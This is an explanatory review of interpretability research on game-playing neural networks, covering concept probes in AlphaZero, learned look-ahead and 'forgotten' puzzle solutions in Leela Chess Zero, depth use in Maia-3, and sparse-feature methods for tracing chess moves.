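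Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To check, the researchers had successive versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, the 64,000-step version was 365 points stronger than the 32,000-step version in sharp openings and 343 points stronger in quiet ones. In the next comparison, the gaps were 152 and 123 points. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and the differences between sharp and quiet openings are small.

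Standard openings became common in AlphaZero's play between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, soon after it had learned the basic value of the pieces. Its choice of first moves narrowed during training, whereas human players' choices widened over the centuries. The entropy of the first move, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures this spread, where $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. White has 20 possible first moves, so an untrained network that gives them equal probability has an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million steps, three training runs had reached 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits. Entropy in human games rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when almost everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is rough, since only 135 games represent the centuries before 1800, and random noise in AlphaZero's self-play keeps some probability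 on poor moves.

AlphaZero's opening preferences sometimes differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to the traditional pawn move. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik made it fashionable. The steps at which all these changes occur also depend on training settings, such as how often the program updates the network that generates its games.

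### Hex: search first, then the network

Because AlphaZero's network learns from its search, the search might use a concept before the network encodes it. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested this with a small AlphaZero-style agent trained to play Hex on a nine-by-nine board. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

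Hex players learn patterns such as the bridge, two separated pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Lovering and colleagues studied nine such patterns. They generated 2,500 boards for each pattern and trained probes to recognise it. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns, and trained the probes again.

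They also tested whether the agent could use each pattern. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two cells and is about to win. The agent wins if it fills the other cell and loses otherwise. These tests go further than the work of McGrath and colleagues by connecting each concept with play.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The search began to pass the tests before the policy network did, and test results began to improve before probe results. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them by imitating the search. The value head could instead have learned the patterns first and guided the search towards them.

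"Discovers" may overstate what the search does, because in a forced position it can find the winning reply by trying moves, without recognising a bridge. Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could pass all these tests with one general rule, to interrupt a chain that is about to win, though the tested agent's scores differed somewhat between patterns.

How deep in the network a pattern was encoded depended on how soon it mattered. The final layers best encoded bridges that were already connected to the edges and could win the game at once, while the middle layers best encoded bridges that were only useful for later. Lovering and colleagues see a similar tendency in the chess plots, where "in check" is clearest in deeper layers than material balance.

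The remaining two patterns concern cells that a player should leave alone. A dead cell, for example, cannot affect the result no matter which player fills it. The trained agent still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests, and the probes for these patterns were weaker. The wasted moves are poor evidence that the agent fails to recognise a dead cell, because its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so an agent that is certain to win loses nothing by wasting a move.

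The probes and the tests improve at similar times, but Lovering and colleagues did not show that the agent misplays the particular boards on which the probes fail. The agent might therefore not use the encoded pattern to choose its moves.

### Correlated concepts and an intervention

McGrath and colleagues raise the same doubt about chess. Their test positions show that a probe works on unseen boards, but the probe might be detecting a correlate of the concept that works just as well on those boards. The usual remedy is to change the concept and keep everything else fixed, but chess rarely allows this. For example, if a queen is under attack from a rook and shields its king from that rook, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations instead of the board avoids this problem, but may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in play.

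Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did intervene on the activations. For a concept vector $v$ and activations $z$, they replaced $z$ with

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the change. They tested this on puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, with 100 positions for each theme. Amplifying a theme's vector could make the network choose a correct move more often. The vectors that best distinguished the theme in unseen positions helped most, as one would expect if the improvement came from the concept and not just from disturbing the network.

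This is better evidence of use than a probe can give, at least for these strategic themes. It does not settle whether AlphaZero uses the concepts that McGrath and colleagues probed.

### Concepts that nobody had listed

Because people had chosen the list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues also broke AlphaZero's activations into factors without using labels, but most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to look for concepts that it uses and people do not.

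For a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ in the activations. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those at the same step of a rejected line, they solve

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

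For example, a layer with two activations might give (2, 1) and (3, 1) over two steps of the preferred line, and (1, 2) and (1, 1) over the same steps of the rejected line. The direction (1, 0) satisfies both constraints, since 2 ≥ 1 and 3 ≥ 1, but (0, 1) fails at the first step, since 1 < 2. Minimising the norm favours vectors that involve few activations. As written, the constraints also allow $v = 0$, so a working version must exclude it. Schut and colleagues also added constraints from lines that the search rejected later in the sequence. They reversed the inequality for concepts that the preferred line avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

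The researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced. They then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the vectors by teachability. For each vector, they collected positions that illustrated it and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, to copy the final version's moves there. They kept a concept only if the student improved on unseen positions of the same kind. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less on the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

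The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the last shared layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. The researchers kept a concept if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

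The novelty filter compares games rather than what players know, and a strong player may understand an idea but seldom reach a position that calls for it.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

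| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown over all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four players improved, but the tests had few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the group's correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

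The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters, although they compared their machine students with others trained on random positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something general, such as that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet manoeuvre to an obvious attack, which would help with almost any of the puzzles. A second group that studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions would have tested this.

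The players' comments are some evidence that they learned more than that. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The player agreed that the provoked pawn was a weakness, and their score rose from zero to two out of four after they studied the concept's four puzzles. Provoking a weakness this way is a familiar idea, but Schut and colleagues suggest that the new part may be the continuation, where White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight without any immediate attack, and the weakened pawn makes the sacrifice work. In another case, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards.

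In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write in places that the results suggest an improvement, though the abstract still presents the study as proof that such teaching is possible. They also write that the concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them. Their main example is a position where most players would continue attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The closest they come to a label is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". This description is so broad that it is hard to tell whether a player who finds the next such move has learned the concept or just become used to AlphaZero's style.

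## Look-ahead in the Leela Chess Zero network

The probes for mate threats suggested that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead, but they could not show whether this affects the move it chooses. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether look-ahead affects move choice in Leela Chess Zero, AlphaZero's open-source counterpart, by studying single forward passes with the search switched off. The network is strong even without search. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well beyond most amateurs.

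### One token per square

This version of Leela is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, while AlphaZero's network is convolutional. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each token, which in a language model is a piece of text. In Leela, each of the board's 64 squares is a token with 768 activations. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters.

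Squares exchange information through attention heads, and each layer has 24 of them. For each square, a head assigns weights to all 64 squares and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. A head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for a given board position. For example, one weight determines how much information passes from h4 to g6.

The policy head scores a move from the final activations of just two squares, the source $s$ where the piece starts and the target $t$ where it lands:

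$$\text{logit}(s \to t) = u_s \cdot v_t$$

The vectors $u_s$ and $v_t$ depend only on the activations at a move's source and target squares, so by the last layer those activations must contain everything that matters for the move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers store future moves in the same way.

Leela's developers trained this network on the results of searches by an earlier version, so its policy head learned to predict those results, as AlphaZero's does. The network normally receives previous positions as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work from the current position alone, which made it easier to alter positions.

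### Choosing the puzzles

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

To exclude puzzles that simple rules could solve, the researchers used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, as a filter. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line, or if Leela gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

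Activation patching required a slightly altered version of each position. A program added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved another piece. It kept only changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but had little effect on the weak network. Such changes should affect look-ahead much more than simple rules.

These choices make look-ahead easier to find, but they limit what the results cover. The puzzles are hard tactical positions with forced lines, and Leela solves all of them. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%.

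### One puzzle through three tests

In one of the puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered version of the puzzle differs on h6.

Jenner and colleagues patched in the twin's activations, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, this did the most damage at h6, the only square that differed in the input. The square h4 became important in the middle layers. In the late layers g6 did, as expected, because the knight lands there. The knight's move doesn't involve h4, which matters only to the rook's move two turns later.

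The same pattern appeared across the dataset. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's target lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own, perhaps because that reply was usually obvious.

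If information at h4 influences the knight's move, something has to carry it to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. In each puzzle in the dataset, they then set only one of this head's attention weights to zero, which in the knight puzzle would be the weight that carries information from h4 to g6. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. However, the other weights had the larger effect in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the first move, so this connection seems to matter mainly for sacrifices.

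Other heads appear to work out what a future move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads, out of 360, whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would move there. For the rook in the example, this would mean cutting the links from h4 in the rook heads, except the link to d4. The network could then still represent the rook's move but not its effects. They ran this test only on lines longer than three moves, which excludes the knight puzzle. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

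The last test was a probe. Given the first move's target $t_1$, it estimates the probability that the third move's target $t_3$ is square $y$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations at square $y$, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, $c$ is a learned constant, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe starts from g6 and should pick h4. A second probe then starts from h4 and should pick d4, the rook's source. On puzzles held out from training, the first probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The 92% depends on the forced lines, because nobody could predict the third move when the opponent has several good replies.

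Together, the tests meet the definition of look-ahead. The probe identifies a particular future move, and the interventions show that information on its target square affects the present choice. In the test of the piece-movement heads, the effect depended on which piece was due to arrive on h4. This makes it less likely that the information there is just a fact about the current position, such as that h4 is a good square for a rook.

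### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where successive moves land. The knight puzzle belongs to set 112 because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. In set 123, all three moves land on different squares.

Patching the target square of the fifth move, the player's third, also affected the choice of the first move. The effect was strong in set 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. In 11223, the opponent's second reply lands where the player has just moved, as after a sacrifice, and the player then moves elsewhere. In 11233, the player's third move lands where the opponent has just moved. Effects for the third move followed the same order in shorter puzzles. L12H12 also carried information from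 the fifth move's target in some sets, so the network seems to reuse the mechanism to look different numbers of moves ahead.

Leela looks ahead to about the seventh move at most. Patching that move's target square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move, including the one about to be played.

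The heads involved also changed with the type of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most in set 112, and more in lines that end in mate. L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines without a mate. Patching any single head had little effect in sets 122 and 123.

To test whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and at least 70% to each expected continuation. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the best line could not end in mate. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

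### Look-ahead or search

The last result is good evidence that the network can represent the continuations of two lines in the same forward pass, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The policy head converts scores into probabilities that add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the others. Two separate look-ahead computations, one for each line, would therefore produce the same result. Cruz found that L12H12 seemed to treat the two lines independently.

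A general search algorithm would also have to evaluate the position each line leads to and use those evaluations to choose between lines, in all kinds of positions. None of these experiments found an evaluation of the position at the end of a line, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines. The differences between puzzle sets suggest several specialised mechanisms, but Leela reuses L12H12 at different distances, which suggests that these mechanisms are more general than a separate rule for each situation.

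Cruz also composed simple positions with two ways to force mate on the third move. Leela sometimes chose neither, whereas a reliable three-move search would find both. Cruz concedes that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In the Sokoban agent, researchers traced the weights that extend a route and cut it back at a wall. There is no comparable account of how Leela constructs a line of play, though researchers could use sparse features to look for one.

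### Playing strength, layer by layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised 2026) examines what happens when Leela fails. Sandmann and colleagues used the same network, which they say has about 95 million parameters, but kept the previous positions in its input.

Their main tool was the logit lens, a technique that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It feeds the activations of a middle layer straight into the output head and so shows which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Leela needs an adapted version because it rescales its activations throughout. Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step, which processes every square separately, and each step has the form

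$$h \leftarrow \text{LN}(\alpha h + f(h))$$

where $f$ is the step's own computation, $\alpha$ is a constant and LN is the rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues set $f$ to zero in all layers after the one they wanted to read, but kept the rescaling. Unlike some later versions of the lens, theirs involves no training to match the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements they were looking for.

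The resulting players competed in a tournament. The table gives their Elo ratings and their choices in a puzzle that the full network solves by sacrificing a knight. Layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Move read after | Elo rating | Preferred move in the puzzle | Probability of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | 351 | Queen move | 7% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | Capture | 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | Capture | 15% |
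| Layer 6 | 997 | Knight sacrifice | 27% |
| Layer 9 | 1055 | Queen check | 19% |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | Knight sacrifice | 39% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | Quiet rook move | 28% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | Knight sacrifice | 49% |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | Knight sacrifice | 88% |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, levels off in the middle layers and then jumps in the last few. The jump comes at about the depth where L12H12 passes information to the first move's target square. The ratings may understate what the middle layers have computed, because the policy head scores each move from that move's source and target squares and cannot use look-ahead information still stored on a later move's square.

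### Solutions that the last layers discard

In the table, the network finds the sacrifice, drops it and finds it again. In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the correct first move.

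Because most of the lost solutions are checks or captures, a middle layer could often find them without looking ahead, simply by favoring such moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and the probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Removing the one weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In a forgotten mate in two, this reduced the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

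Look-ahead thus still works in these positions and still supports the right move. It is less certain how often look-ahead is responsible for the middle layer's success. Sandmann and colleagues selected forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first in layer 13. Cutting the weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, the information may have taken other routes, or simpler preferences may have been enough to keep the move first.

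In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the last feed-forward step must displace it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, while the network's own choice is a quiet move in 68.3%. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the value head on the position after each move, it rated the one after the winning move higher 97.0% of the time.

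### Steering against caution

These figures suggested that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used concepts from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done, but asked which concepts each layer's preferred moves would improve:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ when read from layer $\ell$, $s$ is the position, $s_m$ is the position after the move, and $c$ is a concept such as the safety of the player's own king. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 10 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 50. A layer that gives each move 50% has a score of −20, and one that gives the quiet move 90% has a score of 4. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave increasing weight to protecting the player's own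 king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then calculated which change to the activations would shift each preference in the final output, averaged that change over positions from ordinary play, and used the average as a steering vector. The best setting applied the vector at layer 13 and made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With it, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random vectors had a much smaller effect.

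The experiment shows that steering the network away from caution often restores the solution, but it is less conclusive about why the solution disappeared. The same setting solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the second set that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. Since so many of the answers are sacrifices, a general shift toward riskier moves would help with both kinds of puzzle. Steering vectors for other concepts also helped, though less consistently. Sandmann and colleagues have not traced how the last feed-forward step produces the safer choice.

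On the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it rather than the safe move. The network probably favours the safe move because caution usually works in ordinary games, and this preference carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The complete engine corrects the mistake with enough search, but it would do so sooner if it read its policy from layer 13. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

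### From mechanism to behaviour

In thousands of forgotten puzzles, Leela does not play the sacrifice, which is unexpected given that L12H12 carries information about a future mate back to the present move. Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this because they had excluded every puzzle that Leela got wrong. Their evidence that look-ahead influences the output still stands, but measuring how often it decides the move requires positions selected regardless of Leela's answer.

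When Leela misses a mate in two, it may still have computed the mate, so poor results on chess puzzles would underestimate what its middle layers can do. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, although they ran the causal tests on only one.

### A network that imitates human players

Leela's late layers add most of its playing strength, and in another chess transformer stronger play also depends more on deeper layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a 23-million-parameter model with eight layers of 16 attention heads each. Its developers trained it to imitate human players of different strengths, not to predict the results of a search. It takes an Elo rating as an input, so a researcher can change how well it plays without changing any weights.

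Litman removed each head in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

For example, if heads in layers 2 and 6 each contribute 1, the average depth is 4. If the contribution from layer 6 rises to 3, the average becomes 5, even though layer 2 contributes as much as before.

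The pattern was similar for forks, which here means moves that attack the king and queen at once. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at all ratings, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks. One of these deeper heads attends along the knight's moves, like the knight heads in Leela.

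Quiet moves and blunders also came to depend on deeper heads, as good tactics did, even as the network became less likely to play the blunders. The shift did not depend on how far ahead a player would have to look. Litman found that the solutions of mating puzzles shifted further than the best other move in the same position by 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the higher ratings worked mainly by extending look-ahead, the longer mates should have shifted further.

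Litman did not test for look-ahead directly. Maia-3 also treats each square as a token, so one could repeat the patching experiment at ratings of 700 and 2500 and see whether the square of a future move matters more at the higher rating. Even if it does, the network might only be reproducing the kinds of moves that strong players find by calculation.

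## Sparse features in game-playing networks

The patching experiments showed which squares and attention heads in Leela carry information about future moves, but revealed little about what else the network computes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find features that nobody thought to test with a probe. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes with unknown labels, which researchers have to supply afterwards.

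Working out what a feature represents in a language model relies heavily on judgement, since no simple program can decide, for example, whether a passage is ironic. In a board game, researchers can often write their guess as a rule and have a program check it on every position they have. Suppose a feature seems to mark pieces that a pawn can capture. It is active on 100 squares, 90 of which hold such a piece, and the positions contain 300 such pieces in total. Its precision is then 90% (90 of 100) and its recall is 30% (90 of 300).

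### Scoring a dictionary against the board

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such rules to grade whole dictionaries. They studied two small transformers trained to continue written records of games, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The records list only moves, but earlier researchers had used probes to recover the board from both networks, so a good dictionary should contain the board too.

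For chess, they wrote 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The first score, coverage, finds the best single feature for each property $g$ in the collection $\mathcal{G}$ and averages the results:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

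Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is 1 when feature $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and 0 otherwise. The second score, reconstruction, uses all the features that predict a property with at least 95% precision and measures how well they together rebuild the board.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
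| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The comparison with random networks shows that the features reflect something the trained networks learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that one property is often split among several narrow features. For example, a feature that is active only when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled would have perfect precision for "knight on f3", but if its recall were 0.4, its $F_1$ would be 0.57. Other features can cover the other positions with a knight on f3. The probes have the advantage of being trained on the labels, but their higher scores also show that the dictionaries miss some of what the networks encode.

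Knowing where the pieces stand is a long way from planning. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for features related to plans in a convolutional version of Leela. Like Schut and colleagues, Poupart compared positions from a preferred line of play with positions from inferior lines. The dictionary has a part $c$ for features that the two lines should share and a part $d$ for features that should distinguish them. An extra term in the loss enforces this:

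$$\lVert c^+ - c^-\rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^-\rVert_1$$

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign marks the inferior one. A distinguishing feature with strengths of 3 and 2 in the two lines adds 6 to the loss, while one with strengths of 3 and 0 adds nothing.

The separation mostly failed. A probe using the distinguishing features to tell the two kinds of line apart had an $F_1$ of 0.566 on new positions, and one using the shared features had 0.537. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds were equally common. Poupart also picked the illustrated features by hand. The two main examples concern protected pieces and threats by a rook, which a network could represent without any plan.

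### Sparse substitutes for Leela's layers

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not the computation that produced them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse substitutes for the computations in BT4, a larger Leela transformer with 15 layers, 1,024 activations per square and 32 attention heads per layer. BT4 solves 97% of mate-in-two puzzles and 71% of mate-in-five puzzles without search.

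For the feed-forward steps, also called MLPs, they used transcoders. A transcoder takes the step's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D$$

Top-$K$ keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature connects a pattern in the input to a fixed contribution to the output, whereas an SAE's features only describe existing activations.

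Attention moves information between squares, so it needs a different substitute. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces a layer's 32 heads with thousands of very simple ones, each of which carries a single number. The activation of one such feature at square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\,(w_V^{\top} x_j), \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

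where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that square $i$ gives to square $j$, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $w_V$ are learned, and $d_h$ is the size of the vectors that set the weights. If h7 gives a weight of 0.8 to d3, where the value is 3, and 0.2 to squares where it is 0, the activation at h7 is 2.4, all of it from d3. The terms of the sum thus show where the information came from. Each layer has 16,384 features of each type, and about 30 of each are active on a given square.

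### How well the labels fit

Lin and colleagues wrote rules for some of the features they could interpret and measured precision and recall. They counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 10% of its maximum.

| Proposed meaning | Type and layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | Transcoder, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Piece that the player's pawn can capture | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
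| Square that the player's bishop can reach | Lorsa, 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | Transcoder, 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Player's queen or rook, lost because of a check | Transcoder, 3 | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square of the same colour as the player's king's | Lorsa, 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Starting square of the preferred move | Transcoder, 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

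The last feature is active on fewer than one in 50 of the squares that fit its rule. Lin and colleagues attribute such low recall to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. If so, the label is incomplete, because the feature might be active only for certain pieces or kinds of move that the rule doesn't specify.

Precision also depends on how common a property is. Half the squares share the king's colour, so a randomly active feature would score about 50% on that rule. Squares where the player can give mate are rare, so a randomly active feature would score well below 64.5% on that one. These scores cover only 21 of the about 490,000 features in the two sets of dictionaries.

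Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for how consistently they responded to one pattern, compared with 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for ordinary MLP neurons. The players did not see which squares supplied the Lorsa features' information, which may have lowered that score. Neurons are a weak baseline because they respond to a mix of patterns. Features from a copy of Leela with random weights would have been a stricter baseline, since a feature that only detects knights is consistent even in an untrained network.

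### Building a pathway for one move

To find out which features matter for a move, Lin and colleagues steer them one at a time. If a feature has strength $a$ and writes along the direction $W_i$, they add $\alpha a W_i$ to the activations and run the rest of the original network. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution. They keep the features that most change the probability of the move, 200 of them in their main example. They then remove each of these in turn and link it to any of the later ones that change by more than 10%. The resulting graph, which they call a reasoning pathway, leads from features of the board to the move.

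Because the steering takes place in Leela itself, errors in the substitutes don't accumulate from layer to layer. But a pathway can't include anything the substitutes don't capture. They explain more than 60% of the variance in every step's output. The share is lowest for attention in the middle layers, where as much as 40% of the variance may be missing.

### A mate in one that the network underrates

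In the main example, White can mate in one move by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. Leela gives this move 28.8%, but it gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

The pathway for the mating move includes three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the move's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Steering against them with $\alpha = -2$ lowered it to 0.7%, but that setting reverses their contribution instead of removing it, so the drop to 23.4% is a better measure of how much the network normally relies on them.

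Another feature marks the squares that the opponent's rook covers along its rank. It is correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off. This is good evidence that Leela uses the rook's coverage to evaluate the move, because the edit changes one fact, whether the rook covers h7, and the move would be worse if it did.

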